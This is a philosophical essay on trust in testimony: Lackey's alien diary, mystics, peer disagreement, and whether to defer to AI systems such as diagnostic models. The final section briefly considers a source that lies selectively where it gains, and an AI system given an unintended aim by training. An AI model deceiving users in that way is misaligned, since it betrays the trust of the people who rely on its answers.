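Jennifer Lackey invented a case to refute views like Burge's. Sam, an ordinary man walking in a forest, sees an alien drop a book. He knows nothing about aliens of this kind or their planet. The book looks like a diary in English, and he reads and believes its first page, which says that tigers have eaten some of the writer's people who were exploring Earth.

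Lackey stipulates that the alien's book really is a diary in English, that its author is reliable, and that tigers did eat the explorers. But Sam has no evidence for or against the author's reliability. If a lack of contrary evidence is enough, he now knows about the tigers. Lackey thinks it would be plainly irrational for him to believe the diary. These aliens might normally deceive each other, or their diaries might be what we would call science fiction. They might also write "Twenglish", which looks exactly like English but uses the sign for "not" to affirm things. She concludes that a listener needs some positive reason to trust a speaker, though on her view the speaker must also be reliable.

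Perrine's *In Defense of Non-Reductionism in the Epistemology of Testimony* agrees that Sam doesn't know about the tigers, but denies that non-reductionists have to say he does. Sam has a reason to doubt the diary because he is an adult who knows many ways testimony can go wrong. When the author is human, his experience lets him dismiss most of these as very unlikely. He has no such experience of aliens, so he ought to take these possible failures seriously here. Perrine thinks Sam could have known about the tigers from the diary if he had found it without seeing who dropped it, and so could a four-year-old who saw the alien but hadn't yet learned how testimony fails.

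Malagutti (2023), in *An a priori Shift in Non-Reductionist Accounts of Testimony*, objects that Perrine treats Sam's knowledge that humans sometimes lie as a reason to doubt the alien, but doesn't treat his knowledge that they are mostly honest as a reason to trust it. This difference in treatment seems to me less arbitrary than it sounds, since people often learn that a danger exists before they learn how common it is in new conditions. A man who has eaten hundreds of safe mushrooms from his local wood, and knows that some mushrooms are poisonous, should still be wary of a strange one abroad.

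Malagutti prefers to defend Sam's belief with Burge's original argument. The alien's words are intelligible, so she is probably rational and probably telling the truth. Lackey has only described ways she might be irrational or dishonest, without giving evidence for them. Lackey answers that Sam has no evidence for the alien's honesty either, and can't tell the good possibilities from the bad, so he should withhold belief.

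But one possibility can be more probable than another even when past cases support neither, and the diary itself gives Sam some evidence. If the author wrote Twenglish, an ordinary day's entry would look to him like a series of denials: we did not land at dawn, it was not cold, we did not see tigers. If he instead finds plain statements that form a connected story, Twenglish is a poor explanation, because the author would have to be denying a series of things that happened to form a story. This doesn't help him rule out fiction or a careful lie, which would also be connected.

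Sam might then reasonably be, say, 40 per cent confident about the tigers. That is well short of knowledge but can be enough to act on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) notes that a person can suspend judgement about a claim but not about an action, since a doctor who can't decide whether to operate is not operating in the meantime. If a ten-minute detour would take Sam around the place where the diary reports tigers, he should take it even if he is only 4 per cent confident. He should be much surer before eating an unfamiliar berry that the diary recommended.

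### Would a rational stranger lie?

A rational being can have many true beliefs and still lie when lying serves its interests. Burge recognized this as a threat to his argument. He replied that one function of reason is to present the truth, regardless of anyone's personal interests. A liar may be doing what is best for himself, but his reason is failing in one of its functions. A listener may presume that this isn't happening unless she has special cause to suspect it.

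Graham accepts the Acceptance Principle for the sake of argument but doubts that the nature of reason can support it. Even if reason has this function, it might not perform it reliably. A rabbit's alarm system has the function of detecting danger, yet most of its alarms may be false. The system survives because it works often enough to keep rabbits alive. Similarly, beings might lie most of the time yet tell the truth often enough to make talking worthwhile.

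Graham also points out that much of what people say depends on what they have perceived. Burge once held that perception must be reliable by its nature, but he had dropped that claim by 2003, which leaves a gap in his argument about testimony. *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori* (Graham 2018) explains that by 2011 Burge had also stopped thinking that anyone's justification for believing testimony could be independent of sense experience. He still thought that the nature of reason makes testimony reliable in normal conditions. Sam would need this remaining claim, which Graham's doubts threaten.

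Paul Faulkner described the problem of sincerity as a conflict of interests between listeners, who want the truth, and speakers, who want to be believed whether or not they are telling it. In Graham's account, as Malagutti describes it, social norms help align these interests. People praise truth-tellers and punish those who mislead them, and most of us come to tell the truth without thinking about it.

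This is a better reason than Burge's for trusting the stranger who gives directions, but it doesn't apply to the alien. Her society may have no rule against misleading outsiders, and nobody on Earth can punish her for misleading us. Sam should therefore start with less confidence in her than in a human stranger, even if she is much more intelligent.

### The visionary's side

In *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902), William James concluded that mystical states usually have authority for the people who have them, and have a right to it, but that nobody else has a duty to accept uncritically what they reveal. He noted that locking a mystic up only makes him hold his beliefs more stubbornly. He also argued that mystical experiences are as direct for those who have them as the sense perceptions that assure us of certain facts, a comparison Alston later turned into a theory.

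A mystic's stubbornness is no evidence that the mystic is right. James described a "diabolical mysticism" in which people with delusions hear voices and find hidden importance in ordinary words, much as mystics do, except that the powers they meet are hostile. He therefore thought that whatever comes from the region of the mind behind both kinds of experience needs sifting and testing, as the evidence of the senses does.

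Unlike her listeners, a mystic knows whether she is lying. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that her vision was genuine, a 40 per cent chance that she is honestly mistaken and a 40 per cent chance that she made it up. If she is honest, she can rule out the last possibility. If she otherwise agrees with the listener, her confidence that the vision was genuine should be 20/60, or about 33 per cent. James was therefore right that a vision can justify her in being more confident than her listeners, but the difference in this example is modest.

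She might reply that she also saw something she can't put into words. Peter van Inwagen made a similar suggestion in a 1996 essay about his disagreement with the philosopher David Lewis. Van Inwagen believed that free will is incompatible with determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Lewis, whom he greatly admired, understood all his arguments and still disagreed. Van Inwagen didn't want to conclude that his own belief was irrational, so his best guess was that he had some insight that Lewis lacked. It had to be one he couldn't communicate, since he had already told Lewis everything he could.

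The essay responded to W. K. Clifford's maxim that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. Critics often used the maxim against religion, and van Inwagen replied that it would count equally against most people's philosophical and political beliefs. This is a fair charge of inconsistency, but it gives him no reason to think the insight was his. Lewis could have explained the disagreement in the same way, by claiming an insight of his own that he couldn't communicate. Richard Feldman made this point about disagreements in general: if I think I have private evidence, and you seem to have some too, I have to take account of yours as well as mine.

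### Rating an opponent fairly

David Christensen and Adam Elga have each proposed that when someone disagrees with me, I should judge how likely she is to be right without relying on the reasoning that led to our disagreement. This rule would stop either of us from settling the matter in our own favour. In Christensen's example, two friends who are usually good at mental arithmetic divide a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. The first friend can't fairly use the $43 answer as evidence that the other made a mistake and is therefore the less reliable one tonight.

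Elga put the rule in terms of probability. Before working on a question, I can estimate how likely I am to be right if the other person and I disagree. If we then do disagree, that estimate should be my confidence that I am right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Janice and Danny, who often get different answers to their maths homework. When they have disagreed in the past, each has been right 40 per cent of the time, and both have been wrong the other 20 per cent. If they disagree about a typical problem tomorrow, Danny should be 40 per cent confident in his own answer, however convincing his working looks to him.

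Without this rule, Danny could count every disagreement as a win and conclude from his record that he was the better mathematician. Elga pointed out that this would be absurd. Roxanne made the same mistake with her petrol gauge.

Before they discussed free will, van Inwagen would surely have rated Lewis as at least his equal in philosophy, so he would have had no reason to expect to be the one with the insight. On Elga's rule, he therefore shouldn't be much more than 50 per cent confident that he has it. He can't use the insight to raise that figure, because whether he has one is part of what they disagree about.

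A believer would break the rule by saying that God has opened her eyes and left the doubter's closed. In *Religious Disagreement*, Dormandy describes a more developed version of this reply, in which sin damages everyone's thinking about God, and God has repaired it only in believers. Non-religious people can similarly argue that outsiders lack the values needed to judge well. Dormandy accepts that some group may have such an advantage. But members who discount outsiders before hearing them become worse at noticing their own mistakes, even if most of their beliefs are true. For example, they may refuse to believe true reports that their leaders have committed abuse.

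Nunez can satisfy the rule. If he and the villagers disagree about whether he can see, he must set aside what he learns by sight alone. But he can still count the times he saw a wall ahead, walked towards it and touched it where he expected it to be. The number of villagers who disagree with him shouldn't worry him much, because they all rely on one source, like the guru's followers. So he can stay confident about the sky without assuming that the villagers are fools.

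The rule also allows for very surprising disagreements. In another of Christensen's examples, one friend says that each person's share is $450, more than the whole bill. Something must have gone badly wrong. The other friend knows that she isn't joking, but she can't be as sure that he isn't. Like the mystic who knows that she isn't lying, she can use this fact about herself without assuming that her sum is correct.

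### When the two sides share too little

To follow the rule, a person needs a way to rate her opponent that doesn't depend on the dispute. Danny has years of homework to go on. A mystic and a sceptic may have nothing comparable, because they disagree about which experiences are evidence, what counts as a good explanation and whose judgement to trust. Elga illustrated this problem with two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and many related matters, including souls and the rights of a fetus. Ann will rate Beth as unreliable if she may use these other disagreements, but if she has to set them all aside, there may be no fact about what she would think of Beth's judgement on abortion.

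Without independent grounds, the rule can lead to opposite conclusions, depending on how one completes it:

- I must lower my confidence only if I have independent reason to think my opponent is about as likely to be right as I am.
- I may keep my confidence only if I have independent reason to think I am *more* likely to be right.

If the mystic can't rate the sceptic at all, she can keep her belief under the first version but must weaken it under the second. Katia Vavova defended something like the first in 2014, and argued that deep disagreements therefore give us less reason to revise our beliefs than shallow ones. The first version spares people from having to doubt everything that some stranger denies, but it has the odd result that they can protect their beliefs by learning as little as possible about those who reject them.

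Suppose the mystic knows that she is right about 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions of this kind, and that she and the sceptic make their mistakes independently. If the sceptic is right 60 per cent of the time, she is right in about 73 per cent of their disagreements. If he is right 95 per cent of the time, she is right in only about 17 per cent of them. If she knows only that his accuracy is somewhere between 60 and 95 per cent, she has no good reason to choose any particular figure between 17 and 73 per cent for her chance of being right. In practice, she won't know her own accuracy either.

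Dormandy suggests that two people with different evidence and abilities can still be on a par, and that without further information the other person's chances of being right seem as good as one's own. That is a generous starting point, and often right for two people who have both thought hard about religion. But not knowing how two people compare is different from knowing that they are equal. Someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about it may both put the chance of heads at 50 per cent, but the second should change her estimate much more readily after a few tosses.

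I think the mystic should treat her confidence in the same way. She can keep believing, but she shouldn't claim to know that the sceptic is wrong, and she should look for smaller questions on which they could compare records. She also has less excuse for imposing the belief on others than for arranging her own life around it.

### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

Sometimes both sides agree that one of them is much more reliable. Linda Zagzebski argued in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that the listener should then let the authority's judgement replace her own reasons about the question. Zagzebski adapted the idea from Joseph Raz's account of political authority, and her view is often called preemptionism. Her opponents hold a "total evidence" view, on which the listener should weigh the authority's judgement together with her other evidence.

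The argument for replacement is simple. If a source is right 95 per cent of the time and a listener 70 per cent, she will be right 95 per cent of the time if she always adopts its answer. Every time she overrules it, she risks losing some of that accuracy. The effect is clearest for yes-or-no questions on which the two make their mistakes independently:

| | Share of all questions | How often the source is right |
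|---|---|---|
| They agree | 68% | 97.8% |
| They disagree | 32% | 89.1% |

The source and the listener disagree when exactly one of them is right. The probability that only the source is right is 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285, and the probability that only the listener is right is 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035. The source is therefore right in 0.285/0.32, or about 89 per cent, of their disagreements. If the listener overruled the source in a random quarter of these disagreements, her accuracy would fall to 88.75 per cent, from the 95 per cent she would get by always deferring.

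On these figures, both views lead her to the same answer every time, but they differ about how confident she should be in it. If she replaces her own judgement with the source's, she will be 95 per cent confident in every answer. If she adds her judgement to the source's as evidence, she will be about 98 per cent confident when they agree and 89 per cent when they don't. Suppose a doctor should operate only if she is at least 92 per cent sure of a diagnosis, and each possible diagnosis is equally likely beforehand. If she replaces her judgement with the source's, she will operate whenever it recommends surgery. If she also counts her own, she will operate only when she agrees with that recommendation, and will otherwise order another scan.

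Her opinion can also change the answer if she knows that it is unusually reliable on a particular question. She might be right 99 per cent of the time about patients she has treated for years. When she and the source disagree about one of them, the odds in her favour are 99 to 19, so she is right about 84 per cent of the time. But this works only if she can recognize those cases. If she feels 99 per cent sure but is right in only 80 per cent of such cases, the source will be right in about 83 per cent of the disagreements. People who overestimate themselves may do better by following Zagzebski's rule than by trying to weigh the evidence correctly.

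When several listeners reject a source's answer, they can be more likely to be right than the source, even if it is more reliable than any one of them. Suppose the source is right 95 per cent of the time, four listeners are each right 70 per cent of the time, and all five make their mistakes independently. When all four listeners reject the source's answer, they are right about 61 per cent of the time. If each of them had first replaced her own view with the source's, nobody would have found out that they disagreed with it.

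The listener should give her own view no weight if, given the source's answer, she would be just as likely to hold that view whether the answer was true or false. This happens when she is only guessing. It can also happen when she is well informed but the source has already taken everything she knows into account, as a specialist might after reading her notes. She can check this against past cases whose answers she later learned. If the source was right just as often when she disagreed with it as when she agreed, her opinion added nothing. If it was right 98 per cent of the time when she agreed and 89 per cent when she disagreed, she should keep using her opinion.

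### Deferring to a machine

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies this debate to AI systems, such as those that look for disease in medical images. He uses Christoph Jäger's definition of an epistemic authority, which is roughly a source that is in a much better position than you to reach the truth about some subject, that is able and prepared to help you do so, and that you correctly believe to be such a source. Like Rico Hauswald (2025), Lange thinks some AI systems may qualify.

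One argument against this is that AI systems aren't experts. On some accounts of expertise, including one that Lange attributes to Goldman, an expert must have beliefs and be able to give reasons for them. If AI systems have no beliefs and don't intend to communicate anything, they can't be experts, however accurate they are. But Lange finds it compelling that these systems already serve as epistemic authorities, and he takes this as a reason to reject the requirement for beliefs.

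His opponents could fairly reply that people also rely on barometers without calling them authorities on the weather. Whether to call the system an authority matters little to a user who knows its record, because the calculation with 95 and 70 per cent is the same for a doctor and a machine. It matters more to a user with no record to consult. If Burge is right, she may begin by trusting a rational speaker, but she should want to know that an instrument works before she relies on it.

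Burge would extend some of this trust to machines because, as Malagutti explains, he thought that even something that only imitates rationality has its source in the rational beings who made it. This is plausible for a pocket calculator, whose designers understood arithmetic and built it to give the right sums. But developers of a language model train it on text by millions of people and may not know whether a particular answer is true, and the answer may be a sentence that no rational being has ever asserted.

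Lange argues against replacing one's own reasoning with an AI system's judgment because he thinks the usual objections to doing so are stronger for AI systems than for human authorities. Users may assume that a successful system has already considered their reasons. A system that controls what people read can shield its mistakes from criticism. And if a system gives a diagnosis without reasons, a doctor who sets aside her own reasoning has no reasons left. Lange adds that AI systems don't show hesitation or self-doubt. This is less true of language models, which often express doubt and write out reasons, though a user can't assume that those reasons produced the answer.

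On his own version of the total evidence view, a user should withhold or reconsider her deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly didn't consider.

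If none of these conditions applies, the user should defer. A doctor might apply the last condition if a system reports a tumour where she knows an old operation left a scar. The conditions are sensible, but a user who defers in all other cases is close to following Zagzebski's rule in those cases. She would also need to lower her confidence whenever she disagreed, even if she couldn't say what the system had missed. And the conditions don't help much with a claimant nobody can test, because nobody could have validated it.

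Lange's better argument is that people who keep reasoning for themselves keep their skills. Suppose the doctor stops forming her own opinions, and after some years her accuracy falls from 70 per cent to 50. Her agreement with the system is then no longer evidence that it is right. Even on the total evidence view, she should now ignore her own opinion, so the replacement rule would have become correct because she followed it. She could avoid this by writing down her diagnosis before she sees the system's, even if she nearly always acts on the system's.

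### Knowing the truth and not telling it

A source that answers 95 questions out of 100 correctly may have made five honest mistakes, or it may have known every answer and lied five times. A listener who sees only the overall record can't tell which, but she should treat the two kinds of source differently, because honest mistakes tend to fall on hard questions, while a liar chooses the questions on which lying benefits it.

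Suppose she can identify ten questions on which the second source has something to gain, and these include the five it lies about. It answers only half of the ten correctly, so on those questions she should prefer her own judgement, which is right 70 per cent of the time. Learning more won't improve the source's answers to these questions, because it already knew the truth. Jäger's definition allows for this, since it requires an authority to be both able and prepared to help.

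Lange thinks that AI systems may have fewer conflicts of interest than human experts because they work without social or economic pressures. But the companies that build them are under economic pressure and may profit from what a system recommends. A user can ask what a company stands to gain from an answer, as she would with a drug company's report. A conflict of interest is harder to spot if training has given the system an aim that nobody intended.

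Deciding what to believe is harder still with an alien. In a second version of Lackey's case, the alien tells a man called George that she had oranges for breakfast. Malagutti considers whether she might be lying to hide from humans that orange juice is the only thing that can hurt her kind. He calls this far-fetched, and it is. But we think people rarely have a reason to lie about breakfast because we know what people want and fear, and George doesn't know what the alien wants or fears.
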